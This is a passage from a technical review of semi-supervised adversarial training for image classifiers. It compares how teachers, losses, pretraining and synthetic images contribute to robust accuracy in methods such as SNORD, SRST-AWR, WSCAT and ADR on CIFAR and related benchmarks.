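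An encoder trained only on small images of ten object classes is a hard test of the idea that one model can serve many tasks. The idea suits foundation models better, since encoders such as CLIP learn from a far wider range of images. DeACL's second stage could make such an encoder robust without labels, because the student only needs feature vectors to copy. A developer would then need few-label experiments showing that the robust copy keeps the original's ability to separate unfamiliar classes, and that a linear classifier trained on a handful of labels per class stays robust under AutoAttack. BYORL's transfer results make the first of these more doubtful.

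## Which component produces the gain

A new method for few-label training usually changes several things at once, so comparing it with an older method does not show which change mattered. Researchers separate the changes with ablations, in which they add or remove one component and train again. Most papers ablate only their own components, but together their results show fairly well what each component contributes on CIFAR-10. Each component's contribution depends heavily on the number of labels.

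### What the unlabelled images contribute

Most ablations keep the unlabelled images fixed, so they cannot test whether data matter most. Zhang and colleagues, who developed WSCAT, provide a rough test by comparing three ways of training the same large network. TRADES used only the labelled images. RST used all the images with an ordinary teacher, and WSCAT used all of them with a better teacher and its own attack. They report accuracy under AutoAttack.

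| Dataset | Labels | TRADES, labelled images only | RST | WSCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 25.44% | 42.94% | 52.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 11.31% | 16.56% | 21.87% |
| ImageNet32-100 | 10,000 | 1.40% | 3.68% | 7.27% |

Adding unlabelled images with ordinary pseudo-labels produces 17.5 of the 26.8 points that WSCAT gains over TRADES on CIFAR-10, or 65%. The same step produces 50% of the gain on CIFAR-100 and 39% on ImageNet32-100. Ordinary training on the labelled images gives 79% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, 58% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet32-100, so unlabelled images seem to help most where even a simple teacher labels them well.

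An appendix to *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* varies the data while keeping the labeller the same. The student models trained on a labelled fraction of CIFAR-10 plus 50,000 web images, which a labelling model selected from a pool of 500,000. The labeller was either CLIP or a network trained on the labelled images and a small part of the pool. CLIP's accuracy was 86.8% regardless of the fraction labelled, which suggests that it labelled the images without training on the task. If so, this is a small first test of adversarial training on zero-shot labels.

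| CIFAR-10 labels | Trained labeller's accuracy | Student under PGD, trained labeller | Student under PGD, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 82.9% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 100% | 90.5% | 58.2% | 57.4% |

The paper concludes that the labeller's quality significantly affects robustness, but its figures give little support for this. With 1% of the labels, CLIP is eight points more accurate than the trained labeller, but its student is only 0.7 points more robust. With CLIP as the labeller throughout, robust accuracy rises by 17 points between the smallest and the largest label share. The experiment apparently leaves out the CIFAR-10 images whose labels it withholds, so a larger label share also adds images that resemble the test set. The gain could therefore come from those images or from their labels. The experiment shows that a labeller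 with about 87% accuracy is not enough when most of the images come from the web.

### The teacher with few labels

Wu and colleagues tested SNORD's parts with 450 labels on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the labels on CIFAR-100. They started with a student with an ordinary teacher, then replaced that teacher with a FixMatch teacher and added noise-aware rectification, which mixes soft and one-hot labels, and online distillation, which keeps updating the teacher.

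| Teacher | Additions | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 55.58% | 31.68% | 33.90% | 14.47% |
| FixMatch | None | 79.91% | 48.72% | 48.57% | 22.78% |
| FixMatch | Rectification | 81.81% | 49.09% | 49.84% | 23.13% |
| FixMatch | Online distillation | 81.55% | 48.34% | 48.52% | 23.34% |
| FixMatch | Both | 80.60% | 49.47% | 48.29% | 23.42% |

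The FixMatch teacher raises AutoAttack accuracy by 17.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.31 on CIFAR-100. Rectification and online distillation together add another 0.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on CIFAR-100. The teacher therefore accounts for about 96% of SNORD's gain on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100, although it is the only part that Wu and colleagues took unchanged from earlier work.

Most of the teacher's effect on robustness comes through standard accuracy. With the ordinary teacher, 57% of the CIFAR-10 student's correct answers remain correct under AutoAttack. If that share had stayed the same after the change of teacher, the rise in standard accuracy would have produced about 14 of the 17 points gained in robust accuracy.

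The two additions are harder to judge separately. Wu and colleagues write that each improves robustness, yet online distillation alone lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.38 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small are weak evidence about either component.

The percentages also depend on the order of the steps. Wu and colleagues added rectification and distillation only after improving the teacher, when fewer wrong labels remained. They did not try the two together with an ordinary teacher, but they did add them to ACL and DynACL++, whose teachers start from pretrained weights and do not use FixMatch.

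| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 75.45% | 46.18% | 42.57% | 21.90% |
| ACL with both additions | 81.21% | 48.16% | 50.67% | 21.83% |
| DynACL++ | 76.77% | 46.95% | 42.81% | 21.89% |
| DynACL++ with both additions | 80.54% | 48.45% | 48.92% | 22.20% |

On CIFAR-10, the additions raise robust accuracy by 2.0 points for ACL and 1.5 points for DynACL++, at least twice the gain for a student with a FixMatch teacher. On CIFAR-100, they hardly change robust accuracy but raise standard accuracy by six to eight points, so they would still be useful to a developer who cares about both measures.

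Even with these results, the teacher still accounts for most of the gain. If the additions gave two points to a student with an ordinary teacher, the FixMatch teacher would account for the other 15.8 of the 17.8 points, or 89%. The additions would have to give nearly nine points to reduce the teacher's share to half.

Some evidence suggests that the student's loss matters more when the pseudo-labels are bad. With the same 450 labels, UAT++ reached 27.16% under AutoAttack, 4.5 points below the first row of the SNORD ablation, which also used an ordinary teacher. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 4.1 points. The ablation presumably used SNORD's TRADES loss, which fits the pseudo-label on the unaltered image, while the UAT++ loss does not. Both gaps are several times the gain from rectification and distillation after the teacher has improved.

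### The teacher and the loss with 4,000 labels

Yang and colleagues come closest to a full comparison of teacher and loss. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and report AutoAttack accuracy for all four combinations of an ordinary or FixMatch teacher with the RST or SRST-AWR loss. (They call one combination RST-AWR without describing it, but the name implies the new loss with an ordinary teacher.)

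| Teacher | RST loss | SRST-AWR loss | Gain from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.69% | 49.34% | 2.65 points |
| FixMatch | 49.32% | 51.72% | 2.40 points |
| Gain from the teacher | 2.63 points | 2.38 points | |

Here the order hardly matters. Each change is worth about two and a half points, whichever comes first, and together they add 5.03.

The split is even because the better teacher has far fewer errors to correct with 4,000 labels than with about 450. With 4,000 labels, an ordinary teacher is already right on 81.82% of images, and FixMatch raises this to 95.87%. With about 450, Jiang and colleagues found that only 37.67% of an ordinary teacher's pseudo-labels were correct, while Wu and colleagues report more than 85% for their FixMatch teacher. Wu and colleagues' ordinary teacher was probably better than Jiang and colleagues', since its student reached 55.58% standard accuracy,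 but FixMatch must still have improved on it by far more than 14 points.

SRST-AWR's stronger loss explains a smaller part of the contrast. It adds 2.40 points to a student with a FixMatch teacher, while SNORD's two additions add 0.75. But if SNORD's additions had added 2.40 points after its 17-point gain from the teacher, they would still have made up only 12% of the total gain. The experiments of Wu and colleagues also suggest that the label budget contributes to the contrast. SNORD's lead over UAT++ on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 22.3 points with 450 labels to 3.0 with 4,500, which is close to the teacher's effect in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

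The even split also depends on what counts as part of the loss, because SRST-AWR's loss includes soft pseudo-labels as well as the adaptive weight on the consistency term. With a FixMatch teacher and hard labels, SRST-AWR reached 50.02%. The gain from 46.69% to 51.72% therefore breaks down as follows.

| Step | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RST with an ordinary teacher | 46.69% | |
| FixMatch teacher | 49.32% | 2.63 points |
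| SRST-AWR loss with hard labels | 50.02% | 0.70 points |
| Soft labels | 51.72% | 1.70 points |

The 0.70 points combine the effects of the adaptive weight, label smoothing, a stronger penalty and any other differences in training. Better pseudo-labels account for 86% of the gain if soft labels are counted among them, and 52% if soft labels are counted as part of the loss. So the disagreement between the two views is partly about how to classify soft labels.

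How much a better teacher helps also depends on the loss. FixMatch labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.63 points for RST and 1.93 for UAT++. They raised standard accuracy by 3.64 points for RST and 4.65 for UAT++. The two methods did equally well with ordinary teachers. With FixMatch teachers, RST was more robust and UAT++ had higher standard accuracy, so a ranking of losses made with a poor teacher may not hold with a good one.

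WSCAT's ablation gives a third estimate of how much each component contributes to the gain. Zhang and colleagues trained a version with an ordinary teacher instead of Mean Teacher. They report one score per method, the harmonic mean of standard accuracy and accuracy under four attacks. This score is low if any one of the accuracies is low, and it is not comparable with an AutoAttack figure.

| Dataset | RST | WSCAT, ordinary teacher | WSCAT, Mean Teacher | Teacher's share of the gain |
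|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.21 | 54.88 | 59.40 | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.92 | 23.83 | 27.43 | 55% |
| ImageNet32-100 | 5.71 | 7.09 | 10.59 | 72% |

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the split is again close to even. The teacher's share is larger on the harder datasets, where ordinary teachers do worse. Zhang and colleagues did not train RST with Mean Teacher's labels, so these shares, like SNORD's, were measured by adding the components in only one order.

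Zhang and colleagues also tested which labels the attack should use. WSCAT pushes an attacked image's features away from those of images in the same class, and the full method takes the classes from the student's current predictions. Using the teacher's fixed pseudo-labels instead lowered the score from 59.40 to 57.20 on CIFAR-10, and by less than half a point on the other datasets. They attribute the drop to noise in the pseudo-labels. Relying less on the teacher can therefore improve the score, though on CIFAR-10 the gain was half as large as the gain from a better teacher.

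### The same teacher for every method

Most of SRST-AWR's published lead disappears when competing methods use the same kind of teacher. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues trained SRST-AWR on FixMatch labels and RST on ordinary labels. Ye and colleagues retrained both methods with FixMatch teachers and the same label budgets and network designs. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over three runs.

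| Dataset | RST, original | RST, rerun | SRST-AWR, original | SRST-AWR, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.69% | 50.68% | 51.72% | 51.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.65% | 26.18% | 25.58% | 25.10% |
| SVHN | 42.38% | 49.12% | 50.84% | 45.00% |

In the reproduction, SRST-AWR's lead over RST shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.0 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it goes from 10.9 points ahead to 1.1 behind, and on SVHN from 8.5 ahead to 4.1 behind. SRST-AWR scored about the same as before on the two CIFAR datasets, so a poor reproduction of it cannot explain the change there. RST improved so much that on CIFAR-100 it also beat the original SRST-AWR result, although RST's teacher was less accurate (59.72% against 64.82%).

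The 4.1-point deficit on SVHN could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. SRST-AWR's results there had a standard deviation of 4.16 points over the three runs, compared with 0.10 for RST, so at least one run probably went badly. On CIFAR-100 the runs agree closely and the standard error is 0.1 points, so the deficit there is real under these training settings.

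Those settings did not favour both methods equally. Ye and colleagues tuned RST slightly for better robustness, but copied SRST-AWR's settings from the original paper. On the other hand, SRST-AWR trained for 200 epochs with weight averaging, while RST trained for 100 epochs without it. On CIFAR-100, SRST-AWR's standard accuracy was also 2.9 points higher than RST's, and it matched RST under PGD-20. A stronger consistency penalty might have traded some of that accuracy for robustness under AutoAttack.

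RST's improvement comes from both the teacher and the soft pseudo-labels that Ye and colleagues gave it. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues got 49.32% for RST with FixMatch's hard labels, and the rerun with soft labels reached 50.68%. SRST-AWR leads RST by 0.70 points when both use hard labels and by 0.99 when both use soft ones. Both groups thus found that the rest of the SRST-AWR loss adds up to about one point with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Their agreement may be partly luck, since other settings also differed.

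Ye and colleagues' experiments also show how the SRST-AWR loss combines with the attack from their own method, SSAT-MBI.

| Dataset | RST | SSAT-MBI attack | SRST-AWR loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.68% | 51.21% | 51.67% | 52.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.18% | 26.39% | 25.10% | 25.79% |
| SVHN | 49.12% | 49.83% | 45.00% | 53.21% |

The combination is best on CIFAR-10, but leads RST by only 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the SRST-AWR loss lowers robust accuracy with either attack. The strongest evidence for redesigning the loss and the attack together comes from SVHN, where the combination beats RST by 4.1 points and its three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.11. The new attack or its budget schedule may have prevented whatever made SRST-AWR unstable on its own. The combination also trained for 120 epochs instead of 200, which could have helped.

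### Pretraining and a better teacher as substitutes

Robust pretraining looks very valuable compared with an ordinary teacher and random initial weights, but much less so compared with FixMatch. Wu and colleagues started SNORD's student from DynACL++ weights, kept the FixMatch teacher, and fine-tuned for 30 epochs. The table adds this result to the earlier ones, all measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% of labels | CIFAR-100, 5% of labels |
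|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, no pretraining | 31.68% | 14.47% |
| DynACL++ | 46.95% | 21.89% |
| SNORD | 49.47% | 23.42% |
| SNORD with DynACL++ weights | 50.37% | 23.19% |

On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ scores 15.3 points higher than the student with an ordinary teacher and no pretraining, but adding DynACL++ weights to SNORD gains only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ leads the same student by 7.4 points, but adding its weights to SNORD loses 0.2 points, a difference too small to count as a real effect in single runs.

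Pretraining and FixMatch overlap because both improve the pseudo-labels. In ACL and DynACL++, the pretrained weights also make the teacher more accurate, and on CIFAR-10 FixMatch reaches similar accuracy without them. When FixMatch supplies the labels, pretrained weights can help only by giving the student a better starting point. The gain of 0.9 points is the most direct estimate of this benefit.

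Wu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to poor pseudo-labels. More than 40% of their FixMatch teacher's labels were wrong, and they argue that fine-tuning on such labels loses the advantage of robust features. The short fine-tuning may also have contributed, since the pretrained student had only 30 epochs and SNORD's student normally trains for 200. They did not test whether longer fine-tuning would improve the result.

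A better teacher still helps a pretrained student. DynACL++ with rectification and online distillation, but without FixMatch, reached 48.45% on CIFAR-10 and 22.20% on CIFAR-100, and FixMatch labels raised these figures by 1.9 and 1.0 points. The FixMatch teacher therefore adds about two points when the student already has pretrained weights and protection against label noise, compared with 17 points when it has neither.

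### What each view can claim

The evidence that label quality produces the gain is strongest with about 1% of the labels or fewer. With that many labels on CIFAR-10, replacing an ordinary teacher with a semi-supervised one helps more than any other single change in these experiments, and it still helps twice as much as pretrained weights when the student already has the other improvements. With 8% of the labels, the same replacement produces about half of the gain. A teacher that starts from pretrained weights can also produce good labels, and it comes close to FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

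A new loss can add up to about one point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and more on SVHN if the attack is changed as well. On CIFAR-100, the SRST-AWR loss improved standard accuracy but not robustness. The choice of loss may matter more with fewer labels, as the gap between UAT++ and the first row of the SNORD ablation suggests. The adaptive weight's gain of almost seven points with 500 labels also suggests this, but the comparison model was weak, and Ye and colleagues reran the method only at the larger label budgets.

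There is a good case for using robust pretraining instead of a semi-supervised teacher, but a weaker case for combining the two. The combination gave a small benefit on CIFAR-10, in one run at one label budget. Nobody has reported results for it with 45 labels, where the FixMatch teacher is less reliable and pretraining might contribute more.

Every teacher, loss and set of pretrained weights in these comparisons still needs unlabelled images, but the evidence suggests that more images can't make up for a poor teacher. With 450 labels, the student with an ordinary teacher had the same 45,000 training images as SNORD but was 18 points less robust.

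### A crossed experiment

Separating these effects properly would take an experiment that combines every choice of teacher, loss and initial weights at several label budgets. On CIFAR-10, it could use:

- an ordinary teacher, a teacher fine-tuned from pretrained weights, and a FixMatch teacher;
- the plain TRADES loss and the SRST-AWR loss, both with soft pseudo-labels;
- random and DynACL++ initial weights for the student;
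- 45, 450 and 4,500 labels.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. With three draws of labelled images for each, the researchers would train 108 students. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues needed 4.8 hours to train an RST student and 11.9 hours to train an SRST-AWR student. At those rates, 54 students with each loss would need roughly 900 hours, or 38 days on one graphics card. Training the teachers would take more time, but one pretrained network could be used for every label budget because pretraining uses no labels.

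For each draw, every student with the same type of teacher should receive the same pseudo-labels. Otherwise pretraining could again improve the labels, and the resulting gain could be mistaken for the effect of a better starting point. The researchers should also hold the network, the number of epochs and the use of weight averaging constant, and use validation images to tune the consistency penalty with equal effort for each combination. They should report both standard accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy.

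If label quality is the main limit, students trained on FixMatch labels should score about the same whatever their loss or initial weights. If initial weights matter independently of label quality, pretrained students should still score higher when the pseudo-labels are identical, especially with 45 true labels. A loss that makes better use of doubtful labels should help most with the ordinary teacher and the fewest true labels. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-100 would be even more informative, because FixMatch mislabels many images there even with 10% of the true labels.

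## How close few-label training comes to full adversarial supervision

How close few-label training comes to full supervision depends on the fully supervised model used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a student trained with 8% of the labels matches TRADES trained with all of them when both use the same network. The student is about two points behind stronger supervised methods and more than ten points behind large networks trained on millions of synthetic images. On datasets with more classes, it usually loses a larger share of the reference model's accuracy.

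### Ordinary methods on the same network

Yang and colleagues compared SRST-AWR on CIFAR-10 with three supervised methods: PGD-AT (the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues), TRADES, and MART, which gives misclassified images more weight. All used the same wide residual network. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Labels | AutoAttack | Standard | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
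| SRST-AWR | 12% | 51.88% | 86.06% | 54.69% |
| SRST-AWR | 8% | 51.72% | 84.56% | 54.41% |
| TRADES | 100% | 51.72% | 83.90% | 54.74% |
| MART | 100% | 51.06% | 80.98% | 57.56% |
| PGD-AT | 100% | 50.84% | 85.96% | 54.29% |

With 8% of the labels, SRST-AWR ties with TRADES under AutoAttack and has slightly higher standard accuracy. Yang and colleagues write that with 12% it outperforms all three supervised methods on both measures, but two of those leads are too small to be conclusive. SRST-AWR is 0.16 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack, with a standard error of about 0.13, and 0.10 points ahead of PGD-AT in standard accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.18. MART is clearly best under PGD-20, but its lead disappears under AutoAttack.

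The methods differ in more than the number of labels. SRST-AWR uses an adaptive weight and trains on soft labels from an accurate FixMatch teacher, while the supervised methods train on hard labels. Yang and colleagues also chose SRST-AWR's penalty strength to maximise robust accuracy, but took most settings for the supervised methods from earlier papers.

A fairer reference is AWR, the supervised version of the same method. With all the labels, it reached 87.01% standard accuracy and 51.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. By this comparison, removing 92% of the labels lowers standard accuracy by 2.45 points but robust accuracy by only 0.25 points.

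Adding adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to AWR raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 53.90%. Before each update, AWP shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so training favours weights where small changes raise the loss only a little. SRST-AWR with 8% of the labels reaches 96% of the accuracy of AWR with AWP, a gap of 2.18 points. Most of that gap comes from AWP rather than the extra labels, and AWP could also work with pseudo-labels because it needs only a training loss.

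Yang and colleagues also list a result for TRADES with AWP, but it is identical to the SRST-AWR result with 8% of the labels, including the standard errors. This is probably a copying error, so their table does not show how much AWP adds to TRADES.

### SNORD's claim of 90%

Wu and colleagues measure SNORD by its relative robust accuracy, which is its AutoAttack accuracy divided by that of TRADES trained with every label. They claim that SNORD reaches 90% with less than 0.1% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on TinyImageNet-200.

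The SNORD paper reports a standard accuracy of 48.49% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 17.35% for TRADES on TinyImageNet-200. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) reports the same two figures, along with TRADES results for both CIFAR datasets, so it is probably the source of SNORD's reference figures. The two papers share an author, Shang-Tse Chen, but their first authors are different people named Wu. Both papers use a ResNet-18 with the same attack budget, penalty strength and number of epochs, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled.

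| Dataset | Labels | SNORD, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | Relative robust accuracy | Relative standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 47.12% | 50.10% | 94% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 22.46% | 24.71% | 91% | 78% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 10% | 15.26% | 17.35% | 88% | 86% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 20% | 16.70% | 17.35% | 96% | 97% |

The claim holds on the two CIFAR datasets but narrowly fails on TinyImageNet-200, where reaching 90% would require an accuracy of 15.62%. If accuracy rises linearly between the two label budgets tested there, SNORD would need about 12.5% of the labels to reach that accuracy.

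The claim covers only robust accuracy. At the same label budgets, SNORD reaches between 78% and 86% of TRADES's standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SNORD with 2% of the labels classifies 44.14% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 56.37% for TRADES. Anyone whose classifier mostly receives unaltered images would notice that difference more than the two points lost under attack.

Ratios of this kind also make weak models look better than they are. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same answer is right 10% of the time under any attack, which is already 20% of TRADES's accuracy. UAT++ with 45 labels reaches 22% of TRADES's accuracy, so it hardly improves on such a classifier. Subtracting the 10% from both accuracies before dividing lowers UAT++'s ratio to 3%, but lowers SNORD's only from 94% to 93%.

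### ADR, a stronger supervised method

Wu, Wang and Chen's method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), improves on PGD-AT and TRADES by changing the labels. They found that adversarially trained networks tend to be unsure about the images they get wrong, while ordinary networks are often confident in their mistakes. Training on one-hot labels pushes a network towards full certainty on every attacked image, so ADR softens the labels with the network's own predictions.

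It keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the first's, as in Mean Teacher. The copy's class probabilities $P_t(x)$, softened by a temperature, are then mixed with the one-hot true label $y$:

$$P(x) = \lambda_x P_t(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,y, \qquad \lambda_x = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda - (P_t^{\max}(x) - P_t^{\,y}(x))\big)$$

Here $P_t^{\max}$ is the copy's highest class probability and $P_t^{\,y}$ is its probability for the true class. The two are equal when the copy predicts the true class, so $\lambda_x = \lambda$. Otherwise $\lambda_x$ is lower, which gives the true label more weight. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, because the copy's predictions become more reliable. ADR uses the mixed label to guide the attack and as the training target.

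Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that the copy gives an image of a cat the probabilities 0.30 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The probability for dog is 0.30 higher than the probability for cat, so $\lambda_x$ drops to 0.5 and the target becomes (0.65, 0.30, 0.05). With the uncorrected λ, the target would have been (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), in which dog has the highest probability. The correction always gives the true class the highest probability in the target. If the copy's probability for a wrong class is higher than for the true class by $d$, and $\lambda_x$ stays above zero, the true class leads that class in the target by $(1-\lambda)(1+d)+d^2$, which is positive. If $\lambda_x$ reaches zero, the target is the true label.

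SNORD cannot copy this correction for unlabelled images, because it depends on their true labels.

The next table compares SNORD, which uses 10% of the labels, with three supervised references that use all of them. Every model is a ResNet-18, and accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. The best ADR variant adds weight averaging and, on the CIFAR datasets, AWP.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet-200 |
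|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.10% | 24.71% | 17.35% |
| PGD-AT with ADR | 50.38% | 26.87% | 19.46% |
| Best ADR variant | 51.18% | 28.50% | 20.23% |
| SNORD | 49.14% | 23.94% | 15.26% |
| SNORD relative to TRADES | 98% | 97% | 88% |
| SNORD relative to PGD-AT with ADR | 98% | 89% | 78% |
| SNORD relative to best ADR variant | 96% | 84% | 75% |

The choice of reference hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but replacing TRADES with the best ADR variant lowers SNORD's share by 13 points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet-200.

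Wu and colleagues write that SNORD narrows the gap to ADR under AutoAttack to less than 5%. This is true in percentage points, since the largest gap to PGD-AT with ADR is 4.2 points, on TinyImageNet-200. The relative gap there is 22%.

Missing labels do not explain the whole gap to the best variant. On CIFAR-100, weight averaging and AWP raised PGD-AT from 24.95% to 27.36% without ADR, and neither technique requires true labels. Adding both to SNORD would show more clearly how much the missing labels matter.

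### Larger networks and synthetic images

The most robust classifiers also use larger networks. Wu, Wang and Chen raised the best ADR result to 55.26% on CIFAR-10, 31.60% on CIFAR-100 and 23.33% on TinyImageNet-200 with a wide residual network (WRN-34-10), still without extra images. SNORD's highest CIFAR-10 result, 49.74% with 0.2% of the labels, is 90% of ADR's 55.26%, but part of the difference is due to the network.

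Training on synthetic images raises robust accuracy further. In 2021, a team led by Sven Gowal, who also led the work on BYORL, reached about 65% on CIFAR-10 with a still larger network and 100 million generated images. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang cite this result in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, and note that the best method of this kind on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time used a few hundred million. SRST-AWR reaches 80% of the Gowal team's robust accuracy with 8% of the labels, and SNORD reaches 77% of it with 0.2%.

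The figures for CIFAR-100 are lower, and synthetic images help less. The highest result in Wu, Wang and Chen's comparison was 32.19%, for ADR with a million generated images, only 0.59 points more than without them. On smaller networks, ADR without extra images reached 28.50%, the same as an earlier method that used a million, so better labels for the existing images helped about as much as a large synthetic dataset.

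The usual generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Training takes a real image $x_0$, mixes in random noise $n$, and teaches a network $g$ to predict that noise by minimising

$$\mathbb E\,\big\| n - g\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n,\; t\big)\big\|^2$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so that later steps are noisier. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

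The formula contains no class label, so the generated images are unlabelled. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use robust self-training, with a teacher trained on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. With a WRN-28-10, a million generated images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.2% to 58.4%, and 500,000 web images raised it to 58.6%.

Models trained this way use all the available human labels, but most of their training images have pseudo-labels. With 100 million generated images, human-labelled images make up 0.05% of the training set, a smaller share than in SNORD's most extreme test. But the labeller was trained on 50,000 true labels, compared with 45 for SNORD's teacher.

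### Using fewer extra images

Making extra images and training on them takes a lot of computation. The generator that Ghosh and colleagues used takes about four hours to make a million images on one A100 graphics card, and 16 days to make 100 million. They therefore look for the images that help most, which they expect to lie near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the predicted class.

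Their best selection method, LCS-KM, runs k-means on the labelling network's embeddings of the images. For each image, it computes the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the two nearest cluster centres. An image at distances 3.0 and 3.1 probably lies between two classes, while one at 1.0 and 5.0 is well inside a cluster. LCS-KM fills part of the quota with images for which $d_2-d_1$ is small and the rest at random, because training only on boundary images leads to overfitting. To choose 200,000 of a million generated CIFAR-10 images, it takes 80,000 near the boundary and 120,000 at random.

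The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack budget for SVHN is 0.015, about 4/255. The collected images are web images for CIFAR-10 and the extra training set for SVHN.

| Extra images used | SVHN, collected | SVHN, generated | CIFAR-10, collected | CIFAR-10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 10%, random | 73.0% | 72.4% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| 10%, LCS-KM | 75.2% | 74.8% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
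| 20%, random | 73.2% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 20%, LCS-KM | 75.1% | 75.3% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| All | 75.3% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 58.4% |

Ghosh and colleagues claim nearly identical robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times less extra data. On SVHN, the claim holds even with 10 times less. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy drops by about one point with 5 times less extra data and about three points with 10 times less. LCS-KM clearly beats random selection in every column.

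The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly understates the results of training on all the images. With a different learning-rate schedule, the full sets reached 59.8% and 59.9%, which puts the 20% selections two to three points behind. Selection also accounts for only part of the reduction in training time. Training on all the web images but stopping at epoch 100, as the reduced runs do, gave 57.6%, almost the same as the 57.8% from LCS-KM. Selection made more difference with generated images, giving 57.2% compared with 55.9% without it.

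A second method, LCG-KM, avoids generating images that will not be used. It fine-tunes the diffusion model with an added penalty on $d_2-d_1$, so that the model produces more boundary images. With 20% of the images, the whole process took 15.7 hours and gave 60.2% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 19.1 hours and 60.3% for LCS-KM, and 61.0 hours and 61.8% for the full set.

### Synthetic images when labels are scarce

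The generator's training loss uses no labels, so a developer with 50,000 images and 50 labels could train the same generator as someone with 50,000 labels. They would still need a good labeller. An ordinary classifier trained on so few labels would make too many mistakes, but a FixMatch teacher trained with 450 labels classifies more than 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much pseudo-labels reduce accuracy on SVHN by giving the extra images their true labels instead. With 10% of these images, accuracy under PGD was 86.3% with either kind of label. With all of them, true labels raised it only from 86.0% to 86.4%. But the labeller was trained on 73,000 labels, as in the similar experiment by Carmon and colleagues, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the labeller is wrong 15% of the time.

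Selecting boundary images could make a weak labeller's errors more harmful, because it is most likely to mislabel images that lie between two classes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may work poorly when the labelling network is undertrained. In their experiments, choosing the images with CLIP's embeddings worked about as well. This would remove the need for labels in the selection step, though not in the labelling step.

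In the few-label test with web images, the student with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels kept 96% of the standard accuracy it reached with all the labels, but only 68% of the robust accuracy under PGD. SNORD shows the reverse pattern, probably because it trains on all 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas this student apparently used only the 500 labelled ones. If so, SNORD comes close to full supervision partly because its unlabelled images match the test set so well.

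Results on chest X-rays also suggest caution about using unlabelled images from another source. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-class COVID-19 classifier on about 680 labelled X-rays and over 5,000 unlabelled ones from a different collection. Its accuracy was 58% under PGD with a large attack budget of 0.1. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, because the labelled collection is evenly balanced.

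A generator trained on all the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images could supply images much closer to the test set than web images are. Adding them to SNORD's training set, with pseudo-labels from its FixMatch teacher, would directly test whether the number of images limits its robust accuracy. That accuracy stays near 49.5% with any number of labels above 90, so a clear rise would mean that SNORD had been short of images.

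### Why more classes widen the gap

The same percentage of labels gives fewer labels per class when there are more classes, but that is only part of the explanation. SNORD happens to use the same number of labels per class on both CIFAR datasets. The table gives SNORD's AutoAttack accuracy relative to that of TRADES trained with all the labels.

| Average labels per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet-200 |
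|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 94% | 77% | |
| 9 | 99% | 91% | |
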